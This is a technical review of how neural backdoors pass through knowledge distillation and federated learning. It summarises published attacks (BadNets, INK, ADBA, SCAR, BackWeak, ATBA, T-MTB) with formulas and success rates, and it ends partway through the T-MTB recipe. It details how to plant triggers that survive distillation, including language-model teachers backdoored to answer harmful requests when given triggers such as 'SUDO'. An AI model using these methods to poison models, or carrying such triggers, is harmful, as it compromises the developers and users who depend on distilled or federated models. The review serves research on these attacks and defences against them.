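# Neural backdoors introduced through knowledge distillation and federated learning

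## The basic ideas of backdoors, distillation and federated learning

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute an output from an input such as a photograph or a sentence. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A backdoor is a rule hidden in the weights that makes the network produce an output that an attacker chose when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger.

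Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data. A backdoor can also enter a model in two other ways, even if the model's owner never trains on the attacker's examples. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, which may already have a backdoor. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending changes to its weights, and some participants may be malicious.

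### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a backdoor into a detector of US traffic signs. They added a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, to photographs of stop signs, labelled these copies as speed-limit signs and included them in the training set. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who checked only the average would probably have accepted it. However, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose.

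In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included 250 poisoned documents. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The models wrote coherent text until the trigger appeared, and gibberish after it. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German.

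Three numbers describe such a backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the attacker's target behaviour, which was 90.3% for the stop signs. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows the same behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. In the German experiment, clean accuracy meant staying in English without the trigger, so it was one minus the false trigger rate. This relation does not hold for a sign detector, because misreading a clean stop sign as a warning sign lowers clean accuracy but is not a false trigger.

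A high attack success rate is hard to interpret without the false trigger rate, which is how often the backdoor behaviour appears without the trigger. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested a published language model with a backdoor that unlocks answers to harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 93.3% of such requests with the trigger and 12.7% without it. The unmodified base model gave them to about 1%, so anyone who sampled a few hundred answers from the backdoored model would notice a problem.

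Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, state the definition formally. Write $f$ for the backdoored classifier, $x$ for an input with true label $y$, $x \oplus \eta$ for the same input with the trigger applied, and $y_t$ for the attacker's target. Then, for small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$,

$$\Pr[f(x)=y] \ge 1-\varepsilon, \qquad \Pr[f(x\oplus\eta)=y_t] \ge 1-\delta.$$

They also require that an honest model should rarely answer $y_t$ when it receives the trigger. Some patterns, known as universal adversarial perturbations, fool honest classifiers too. If the trigger is one of these, a high attack success rate in a distilled student may show only that the pattern fools most networks, not that a backdoor passed from teacher to student.

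The trigger can also be a feature already in the scene. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes backdoors with such triggers, called semantic backdoors. For example, an image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird, so the attacker doesn't need to edit the image.

### Knowledge distillation

Distillation gives a developer a small, cheap model with much of the ability of a large one. The small model, called the student, is trained to imitate the large one, called the teacher, on a set of inputs called the distillation data. The technique is routine for language models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova et al., 2026) gives the examples of DeepSeek-R1, whose developers distilled its reasoning into smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, whose smaller models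 were also produced by distillation.

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Suppose a sign detector gives "stop" a logit of 6, "speed limit" 2 and "warning" 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 98%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At temperature 4 they are about 63%, 23% and 14%. The order is the same, but the differences among the wrong answers are now large enough for a student to learn from. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the temperature for this purpose. It gives the example of an image of a BMW, which a network may give a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but one still many times higher than its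 probability of being a carrot. Such ratios contain much of what the teacher has learned about which classes are similar.

The standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, has two parts. In the form that Wang and Zhao give, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(p_S, y) + \alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}).$$

The first part is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_S$, where $p_S$ is the probability that the student gives to the true label $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_{T,i}^{\tau}\log(p_{T,i}^{\tau}/p_{S,i}^{\tau})$, which is zero only when the student's softened probabilities equal the teacher's. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels. A developer whose distillation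 data have no labels drops the first part, so only the teacher's outputs correct the student.

The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the gradient of the distillation loss shrinking as the temperature rises. Hinton and colleagues showed that the gradient with respect to each student logit is the student's softened probability minus the teacher's, divided by $\tau$. At high temperatures, with the logits centred on zero, this is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(N\tau^2)$, where $z_i$ and $v_i$ are the logits of student and teacher and $N$ is the number of classes. In that limit the student learns to match the teacher's logits, including those for classes the teacher would never predict.

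In the same paper, Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits and left every 3 out of the distillation data. The student still recognised most threes, misreading 133 of the 1,010 in the test set. After they raised its bias term for "3", a single number added to its score for that answer, it misread only 14. The student had learned about threes from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when it classified other digits. A backdoor might pass to a student in the same way, even if the student never sees the trigger. This is harder, though, because the digit 3 resembles other digits, while a good attacker wants the trigger not to affect the teacher's ordinary outputs. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive distillation may have to let it affect those outputs slightly.

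How much can leak from teacher to student depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student is trained on. A language model generates text one token at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In logit distillation, the student learns to match all of these probabilities at every position. In sequence distillation, the teacher first generates a complete output $\hat{y}$ for each input $s$, and the developer then trains the student on that text as if a person had written it, with the loss $-\log p(\hat{y}\mid s)$. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced this method for machine translation. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) describes it as offline hard distillation, in which the target at each position is a single token.

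In principle, a sequence method should weigh every sentence the teacher might produce. There are far too many, so Kim and Rush used one likely sentence found by beam search, which extends several promising partial sentences at once. A single sentence covers only a small part of the teacher's probability distribution. When they had the teacher choose the most probable next word at each step, the resulting translation accounted for an average of 1.3% of the teacher's total probability from German to English and 2.3% from Thai to English. If a teacher assigns slightly more probability to the attacker's target but still writes a normal sentence, the shift appears in the outputs used for logit distillation but not in that sentence.

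The two methods also need different access. Generated text is enough for sequence distillation, so a developer can do it through an online service, while logit distillation needs the teacher's scores and, in its simplest form, a student with the same vocabulary. (In a variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it.)

### Federated learning

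In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed federated learning for data that should stay where they are, such as what people type on their phones. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data, and a central server combines the results into one global model. Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats these steps over many rounds.

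1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends them the current global model.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, often passing over the data several times.
3. Each client returns its changed model, or only the difference from the model it received, which is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the global model.

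In symbols, let $G^t$ be the global model in round $t$, $S_t$ the chosen clients, $L_i^{t+1}$ the model that client $i$ returns, $n_i$ its number of training examples and $n$ the total over the chosen clients. Then

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \sum_{i\in S_t}\frac{n_i}{n}\left(L_i^{t+1}-G^t\right).$$

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use a version with equal weights and an extra factor, the global learning rate, which lets the server move only part of the way towards the average.

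How well averaging weights works depends on the models' starting weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit classifiers on separate samples of 600 images and averaged their weights. The averaged model was bad when the classifiers had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either classifier. The server therefore starts every round by sending out a common model, which gives a malicious client an up-to-date copy of its target whenever the server picks that client.

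With 100 equally weighted clients, one client's update enters the average at a hundredth of its size. A backdoor submitted only once, in an update of normal size, therefore tends to have little effect. A client can compensate by enlarging its update, which is the basis of an attack called model replacement. The server cannot treat every unusual update as an attack, because even honest updates differ a good deal. Client data are typically non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from one client to the next. For example, one person may type in Welsh and another mostly about football.

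*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device from cross-silo systems. Cross-device systems train on phones and similar hardware, drawing between 50 and 5,000 devices per round from a population of a million to ten billion. The server has no lasting identifier for a device, which will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the chosen devices drop out before a round ends. Google's Gboard keyboard and Apple's QuickType keyboard were early examples. Cross-silo systems join some 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or drug companies, that know one another's identity and can take part in every round. An attacker can enter a cross-device system with a few compromised phones but may wait a long time for the server to pick them. A hospital is harder to compromise, but an attacker who succeeds can send an update every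 round.

Updates can reveal private data. In a word predictor, for example, some weights change only if the user typed a certain word. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the true values are 3 and 5 and the mask is 7, the server receives 10 and −2, which still add up to 8. The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so each masked value looks uniformly random and reveals nothing on its own. It still works if up to a third of the clients drop out. The server can no longer see the size or direction of each update, or tell which client contributed what, but it still sees the sum and the new global model.

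Bonawitz and colleagues assumed that all clients follow the protocol honestly and that the server is the party to guard against. In a backdoor attack, the clients are the threat and the server needs protection. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) that the masks hiding each client's update from the server also make it impossible to screen individual updates for corruption.

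### Who controls what

The table compares both routes with ordinary poisoning, in which the attacker plants examples in a training set that the defender holds in one place.

| | Poisoning a central training set | Distilling from a malicious teacher | Federated learning with malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Attacker supplies a small share; defender holds all of it | Attacker controls the teacher's | Attacker controls its own clients' data; the server sees none |
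| Labels | Attacker sets those of the planted examples | Defender supplies true labels, if any; the teacher supplies the rest | Attacker sets those on its own clients |
| Teacher weights | No teacher | Attacker | No teacher |
| Distillation data | None | Defender; attacker may guess which | None |
| Updates | Defender computes them | Defender computes them | Attacker writes its own clients' updates |
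| Aggregation rule | None | None | Server |
| What the defender can inspect | All data and the finished model | Distillation data, teacher outputs and the student; teacher weights if public | Individual updates, or only their sum under secure aggregation; the global model |

Ordinary poisoning can require very few documents. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 250 documents were enough, or 0.00016% of the training tokens, although 100 were not. But those documents are in the defender's own collection, where a good enough filter could find them. The owner of a distilled student may have no such document to find, because the owner chose the inputs and every answer the teacher gave may be harmless.

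Distillation into a fresh student carries over only the teacher's outputs, not its weights, so a backdoor is harder to transfer this way than through ordinary reuse of a downloaded model. In one case of such reuse, Gu and colleagues retrained only the last layers of their backdoored detector on clean images of Swedish traffic signs. The trigger still cut accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, because the neurons that responded to it had stayed in place.

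Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. De Muri and colleagues assume that the attacker can anticipate which public datasets people will use for distillation, and argue that this is realistic because a few popular ones dominate. Wang and Zhao assume that the attacker has no access to the student's data, design or training method, and has only data from a similar distribution. An attack that works under Wang and Zhao's assumptions is more worrying, because the attacker can publish one teacher and compromise anyone who distills from it.

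Attackers in federated learning are powerful because they can write the update itself. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a word predictor with 80,000 participants. For the backdoor to work half the time, an attacker had to compromise 400 participants if they only poisoned their data and otherwise trained as instructed, but only 8 if they could send any weights they liked. Some systems exchange predictions instead of weights, which prevents attackers from sending arbitrary weights and introduces a form of distillation.

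Federated training usually continues after the attack, and each honest round can weaken the backdoor. Further clean training can also weaken a backdoor in a centrally trained model. Souly and colleagues found that the German-switching backdoor slowly weakened over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, and that the rate varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In distillation, by contrast, the attacker has no later round in which to repair a backdoor that failed to transfer to the student.

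## Backdoored image classifiers as teachers

Most backdoors in image classifiers fail to transfer if the developer distills on clean images. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each a different published backdoor. Some triggers were small patches and others were faint patterns spread over the whole image. The teachers gave the attacker's answer on 94% to 100% of triggered images. They then distilled a student from each teacher on 10,000 clean images. The students' attack success rates ranged from 0% to 18%, and seven of the ten were below 5%. A student with no backdoor would have a rate of about 3% if it misclassified a quarter of its images and its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

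### The argument from clean inputs

To plant an ordinary backdoor, the attacker trains the teacher $T$ to minimise two losses at once:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{CE}(T(x),y) + \mathrm{CE}(T(x\oplus\eta),y_t)\right].$$

The attacker trains the teacher $T$ to classify clean images accurately and to predict $y_t$ when the trigger $\eta$ is present. The developer, who doesn't know about $\eta$, then trains the student $S$ to minimise $\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))\right]$ over clean images, so the trigger does not appear in the loss. If a backdoored teacher and one without a backdoor gave exactly the same probabilities for every clean image, a developer who used the same starting weights and image order would get the same student from both.

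A student can therefore respond to the trigger only if some part of this account is wrong. The distillation images may contain the trigger. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) demonstrates that if an attacker has put it there, even a clean teacher can produce a backdoored student. The backdoor may also slightly change the teacher's answers to clean images. Or the trigger might fool the student regardless of which teacher it learned from.

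### INK: a trigger that clean images already contain

Some developers distill on trusted data precisely to get rid of backdoors. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, designed an attack on these developers. Their trigger is high image variance, which is roughly high contrast. To measure it, they average the colour channels of an image to get grey values $g_{jk}$ with mean $E$, and compute

$$V = \frac{a}{hw-1}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{k=1}^{w}(g_{jk}-E)^2,$$

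where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width in pixels and $a$ is a fixed scaling factor. A photograph of a plain wall has a low $V$ and a photograph of a zebra has a high one.

In the simpler version of the attack, the attacker takes training images whose variance is above a threshold and relabels them as the target class. The teacher learns to associate high variance with the target class. Some of the trusted images the developer uses for distillation also have high variance, so the teacher mislabels them and the student learns the same association. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor by changing an image's pixels just enough to raise its variance. In a second version, the attacker leaves the labels correct but adds small perturbations that obscure an image's natural features, so the teacher learns to rely on variance instead.

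The attacker must alter a small part of the teacher's training data, but doesn't need to know the design of either model or see the trusted data. Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate above 98% after distillation, compared with an average of 1.4% for earlier attacks. However, unaltered images with high variance also activate the backdoor, so a developer whose trusted images are correctly labeled could compare the labels with the teacher's predictions and find the errors concentrated in high-contrast images. De Muri and colleagues apply similar reasoning to language models, using triggers made of several words.

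### ADBA and SCAR: rehearsing the distillation

In 2021, Ge and colleagues introduced a different approach, the anti-distillation backdoor attack (ADBA). The attacker trains a surrogate student to imitate the teacher while the teacher is still in training, and optimises the trigger so that images carrying it are classified as the target class. The attacker doesn't need to know the design of the victim's student, because the surrogate stands in for it. However, Wang and Zhao point out that such work, including ADBA, often assumed that attacker and victim use the same dataset.

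An ADBA teacher still misclassifies images containing the trigger, so a platform that hosts models might detect the backdoor before anyone downloads it. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to build a teacher that classifies triggered images correctly but whose students misclassify them. They first tried to hide an ADBA backdoor by fine-tuning the teacher until the correct class scored slightly higher than the target class on triggered images. On 50 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the attack's success rate on students never exceeded 46%.

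Their own method, SCAR, includes the distillation in the teacher's training objective. With $S$ now standing for the surrogate student, the attacker chooses the teacher's weights $\lambda$ to minimise the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{CE}(T(x),y) + a\,\mathrm{CE}(T(x\oplus\eta),y) + b\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y) + c\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x\oplus\eta),y_t),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights. The teacher should be right with and without the trigger, and the surrogate should be right only without it. The surrogate's weights $\omega$ come from ordinary distillation on clean images, with its own loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$.

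The difficulty is that the last two terms depend on the teacher only through the surrogate's training. To improve them, the attacker has to work out how a small change in $\lambda$ would alter the $\omega$ that results. At the end of the surrogate's training, the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$ with respect to $\omega$ is zero, and it must remain zero after $\lambda$ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

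$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial\lambda} = -H_{\omega\omega}^{-1}H_{\omega\lambda}, \qquad \nabla_\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = g_\lambda - H_{\omega\lambda}^{\top}H_{\omega\omega}^{-1}g_\omega.$$

Here $H_{\omega\omega}$ and $H_{\omega\lambda}$ are matrices of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}$, and $g_\lambda$ and $g_\omega$ are the direct gradients of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$. Inverting $H_{\omega\omega}$ is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so Chen and colleagues approximate the product with a fixed number of iterations. They also restart the surrogate from random weights in every round and train it for a limited number of steps. Even so, Wang and Zhao estimate that producing one CIFAR-10 teacher takes about 21 hours on a high-end graphics card.

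Before these steps, Chen and colleagues optimise the trigger. They search for a pattern that makes both a clean teacher and a student distilled from it output $y_t$, with a limit on how much the pattern can change any pixel. The attacker needs no information about the victim's student or distillation method, because the optimisation uses the attacker's own data and surrogate student.

The resulting teachers look clean. Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for an unusually small pattern that can push every image into one class. It found nothing in two of three teachers. In the third, it flagged two classes, but neither was the real target.

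### BackWeak: a slow change to a clean teacher

Wang and Zhao fine-tune a clean teacher without the surrogate, using data in which 30% of the images carry the trigger and the target label. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is a hundredth of the original. They freeze the last layer so that the earlier layers have to learn the association between trigger and label, and they randomly flip and crop the trigger to stop the teacher from memorising one exact arrangement of pixels.

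The trigger is faint, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. Wang and Zhao optimise it to raise the probability that the clean teacher assigns to the target class, but pause this objective whenever the teacher classifies more than 5% of triggered images as that class. A second loss penalises any misclassification the trigger causes.

The small learning rate is essential. In CIFAR-10 experiments, fine-tuning the teacher at the original rate of $10^{-2}$ gave an attack success rate of 100% on the teacher but only about 4% on the students. The students' rate rose to between 8% and 34% at $10^{-3}$, depending on the distillation method, and to between 97% and 99% at $10^{-4}$. Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ also reduced the teacher's clean accuracy from 91.2% to 87.2%. Wang and Zhao argue that fast training adds the backdoor as a separate rule, which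 leaves outputs on clean images unchanged, while slow training mixes it into the features that the teacher uses for all images.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the student's attack success rate rose from 18.5% when the weight $\alpha$ on the teacher's outputs was 0.1 to 86.1% at 0.3 and 99.5% at 0.9. In the second, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased the success rate from 21.1% to 96.0%. A higher temperature gives more influence to the small probabilities of wrong classes, where a trace of the backdoor in clean outputs would be. A developer who relied mainly on true labels would have been much safer, and in the first experiment would not have lost any clean accuracy, which was 90.1% at a weight of 0.1 and 88.1% at 0.9.

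Wang and Zhao assume that the attacker has only images similar to the victim's, so they gave attacker and victim separate halves of each dataset. They also distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds pictures from ImageNet. The students' clean accuracy fell, but the backdoor transferred slightly better than with CIFAR-10.

### How often the attacks succeed

The table gives attack success rates in percent, and each range covers three students with different designs. Besides logit distillation, the experiments used feature distillation, which matches the values in the teacher's inner layers, and relation distillation, which matches relationships among examples or classes. The ADBA figures come from a re-implementation by Wang and Zhao.

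| Attack | Dataset | Teacher's clean accuracy (before attack) | Teacher's attack success | Students, logit | Students, feature | Students, relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, Wang and Zhao | CIFAR-10 | 73.8 (90.6) | 97.6 | 91.6–95.6 | 92.6–96.8 | 89.8–90.7 |
| ADBA, Wang and Zhao | ImageNet, 50 classes | 27.3 (74.1) | 90.1 | 53.8–62.0 | 92.7–96.0 | 80.6–85.0 |
| SCAR, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 92.5 (94.1) | 1.5 | 86.3–99.9 | 77.3–99.9 | 90.1–99.9 |
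| SCAR, Chen and colleagues | ImageNet, 50 classes | 64.3 (70.1) | 2.1 | 53.6–81.7 | 53.0–74.3 | 61.2–92.0 |
| BackWeak, Wang and Zhao | CIFAR-10 | 88.0 (90.6) | 100.0 | 93.1–99.2 | 89.1–99.9 | 60.8–97.9 |
| BackWeak, Wang and Zhao | ImageNet, 50 classes | 71.7 (74.1) | 99.9 | 69.7–81.4 | 91.9–98.5 | 78.9–95.8 |

Wang and Zhao used a ResNet-34 teacher with MobileNet-V2, ShuffleNet-V2 and DenseNet students. Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 teacher with the same students, except for EfficientViT in place of DenseNet. The two groups also divided their data differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

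Attack success varies considerably with the student's design. SCAR was usually weakest on EfficientViT, whose structure is the least like the teacher's. BackWeak's low figure of 60.8% was for ShuffleNet-V2. With the other CIFAR-10 teachers, VGG-16 and RegNet-Y, success on ShuffleNet-V2 was also only between 53% and 65% in three of the four feature and relation tests.

ADBA's high success rates on ImageNet are misleading. Its teacher classified only 27.3% of clean images correctly, and adding the trigger raised the share of target answers by only 17.6 percentage points, so the teacher must have given the target answer to roughly 70% of clean images. The DenseNet student with feature distillation had a success rate of 96.0%, but the trigger added only 8.6 points. Such a student has a very high false trigger rate, and its developer would discard it. The re-implementation may partly explain these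 results, because Wang and Zhao limited the trigger's pixel values to 1/31, while the tightest limit Ge and colleagues tested was 1/10.

### Backdoors or universal adversarial perturbations?

If $k(x)$ is the class that an honest classifier predicts for an image $x$, a single pattern $v$ is a universal adversarial perturbation when

$$\Pr[k(x+v)\neq k(x)] \ge 1-\delta, \qquad \|v\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

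where $\delta$ is small and the second condition limits the size of the pattern. An attacker can also aim the pattern at one class. These patterns often work on networks of a different design from the one used to find them.

Wang and Zhao argue that ADBA and SCAR depend on this effect. They test for it by applying the trigger to an unattacked model and measuring how much the share of images assigned to the target class rises. They call a trigger weak if the rise is at most about 10 percentage points.

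On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger fails this test. It caused a clean teacher to assign 94.4% of images to the target class, and students distilled from clean teachers to assign 85% to 97%. In six of nine comparisons, it worked better on the clean teacher's student than on the ADBA teacher's student. These results give no reason to think that a backdoor passed from teacher to student. On ImageNet, the same method produced a trigger with almost no effect on clean models, but the attack severely reduced the teacher's accuracy.

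A further experiment is less conclusive than Wang and Zhao suggest. They weakened ADBA's trigger until it had no effect on a clean teacher, and the students' attack success rates fell to between 7% and 19%. But the ADBA teacher's rate also fell, to 8%, so there was hardly any backdoor left to transfer. At an intermediate strength, the trigger raised the share of images that the clean teacher assigned to the target class by 55 percentage points, while the students' attack success rates were 76% to 83%. A real backdoor could explain some of the gap between the clean teacher and the students, but the experiment lacks the necessary comparison with students of a clean teacher.

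The case against SCAR is more indirect, because Wang and Zhao tested a simplified version without the surrogate. They optimised a trigger against clean models and then trained the teacher to resist it. When the trigger could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, it worked on students less than 5% of the time. With a limit of 32 levels it worked 84% to 88% of the time, but it also raised a clean teacher's share of target answers by 90 percentage points. When they substituted BackWeak's weak trigger, the success rate on students was about 2%. They conclude that SCAR trains the teacher to resist a pattern that fools most networks, and that the student never learns this resistance. The argument from clean inputs supports their conclusion, since clean images also reveal little about a teacher's resistance to a trigger.

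Chen and colleagues' own experiments partly support this. When they replaced the optimised trigger with a fixed white patch, no student's attack success rate exceeded about 2%. They list a rate of exactly 0% for every clean model, but those figures probably do not come from testing the optimised trigger on clean models, because they had designed it to fool those models.

However, the surrogate does raise the attack's success rate. With logit distillation, the rates for the three CIFAR-10 students were 83%, 52% and 31% without the surrogate, and 99.9%, 99.0% and 86.3% with full SCAR. Either the surrogate's training makes students more vulnerable, or it prevents the teacher's resistance from reaching them. Applying SCAR's trigger to an EfficientViT student of a clean teacher would help distinguish these explanations.

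BackWeak passes the test on both datasets with a ResNet-34 teacher. Its trigger raised the share of target answers by less than 6 percentage points in every clean model. With RegNet-Y teachers, the rise slightly exceeded 10 points in a few cases. A plain white 5-by-5-pixel patch, which had almost no effect on a clean teacher, also transferred, with success rates of 75% to 91% in MobileNet-V2 students. These results are good evidence that a teacher can pass on a real backdoor through clean images.

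SCAR can still do harm despite this criticism. A platform could test the teacher on the exact trigger, find nothing wrong and approve it, even though its students would misclassify triggered images. But if the pattern also fools clean networks, a developer gains little by finding a more trustworthy teacher, and the attacker may not need to publish one. Wang and Zhao argue that attackers would still often prefer a backdoor, because a simple patch should withstand changes in lighting and angle better than a delicate perturbation. They describe physical attacks on distilled models as unexplored.

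### Distillation without real images

Everything above assumes that the developer has suitable clean images. Privacy law or commercial secrecy may rule that out, and in data-free distillation the developer uses substitutes. One common method trains a generator $P$ to produce images on which teacher and student disagree,

$$\max_P\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))\right],$$

while the student trains to remove the disagreement. The teacher thus helps to determine the images as well as the answers.

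Hong and colleagues explain how this can recreate a trigger that nobody supplied. Suppose the teacher and student agree on an image $x_0$. Adding the trigger switches the teacher's prediction to the target class but leaves the student's unchanged, because the student has no backdoor. With two classes, for example, if the teacher then gives the target a probability of 99% and the student gives it 1%, the divergence rises from zero to about 4.5. A search for disagreement can therefore find something close to the trigger, and the student then learns the teacher's response to it.

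They tested this with the ZSKT method on the ten teachers described at the start. Three backdoors transferred with success rates above 90%, and a fourth reached 74%. The simplest backdoor, triggered by a grid pattern in the corner of the image, succeeded on 96.9% of triggered images. After distillation on clean images, the rate was only 4.3%, which also shows that the grid is not a universal perturbation. The attacker did not need a surrogate, a special trigger or any knowledge of the student.

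Hong and colleagues tested indirectly whether the generated images resembled triggered ones. They shuffled the channels in the teacher's last layers, which disrupts its predictions on ordinary images more than on triggered ones. Some of the generated images behaved like triggered images under this test.

Hong and colleagues also distilled on patches cut from a single large photograph, so the teacher was not used to make the images. The grid backdoor still transferred with a success rate of 99.6%, and a watermark-like trigger with 100%. Recreated triggers therefore do not fully explain the transfer. Hong and colleagues attribute it to the teacher's probabilities, which may carry backdoor information even when the images have no deliberate trigger. They also suggest that the watermark looks enough like random noise for some altered patches to resemble it.

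Backdoors do not always transfer to the student. With ZSKT, a wave-like trigger spread over the whole image had a success rate of 0%, and a faint perturbation spread over the image had 0.3%. The teacher's depth also mattered. The grid backdoor transferred almost completely from a 16-layer teacher, but with a 40-layer teacher, the same trigger had a success rate of only 4.6% in the student. There has been little follow-up work. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) still described the security of data-free distillation from untrusted teachers as largely unexplored.

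## Backdoored language models distilled on data without the trigger

Most published backdoors in language models do not transfer to a student if the distillation data lack the trigger. De Muri and colleagues tested six Llama 2 teachers, each with a different backdoor that makes it answer harmful requests when triggered. They distilled each teacher into an unmodified Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a popular public instruction dataset. They sent 300 harmful requests to every model, with and without the trigger, and had another language model judge the responses. The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

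| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | One rare word | 2.7 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| MTBA | Any one of several words | 5.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| CTBA | Several words together | 5.3 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| VPI | A mention of OpenAI | 3.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
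| RLHF-p | "SUDO" at the end | 12.7 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

No student's attack success rate reached 6%. The largest effect of a trigger on any student was 3 percentage points, or nine requests out of 300. The trigger words appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the students had almost no data from which to learn the backdoor, just as student image models learn little about a trigger from clean images.

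Five of these backdoors worked at most 37% of the time even in the teacher, so their failure to transfer is weak evidence about stronger ones. The "SUDO" result is better evidence, because the attack success rate fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

### Triggers made of common words

Attackers usually choose rare triggers so that nobody activates the backdoor by accident. But the distillation data won't contain a rare trigger, so the student never trains on it. To make the backdoor survive distillation, an attacker needs trigger words that appear in the distillation data without revealing the backdoor.

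Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, tried to pass a backdoor from one text classifier to another through distillation on data without the trigger. Their attack, ATBA, takes candidate trigger words that occur only in training texts of the target class and discards the most obvious ones, such as "good" if the target class is positive reviews. The attacker then trains a backdoored teacher and a surrogate student together. After each batch, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to find replacement words that push the surrogate further towards the target class. For customer reviews, the final trigger words were "bonus" and "faster".

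Across five classification tasks, the students' attack success rates ranged from 60% to almost 100%. On the customer reviews, the success rate of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. However, Cheng and colleagues found that ATBA's trigger still worked when the teacher was clean, the same problem as with ADBA's image trigger. "Bonus" and "faster" come from positive reviews, so a clean classifier may also treat them as signs of a positive review, and part of the attack's success probably doesn't come from a backdoor.

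De Muri and colleagues designed T-MTB (transferable multi-token backdoor), a trigger for text-generating models. They build it in four steps.

1. The attacker guesses which dataset the developer will use for distillation and picks words that are common in it. In the main experiments there are three.
2. The attacker inserts all three words at random places in a set of instructions and pairs these with the target behaviour, such as a harmful answer or a reply in French.
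3. The attacker adds ordinary instructions with normal answers, but leaves out every instruction that contains any of the trigger words.
4. The attacker fine-tunes the teacher on the combined set.

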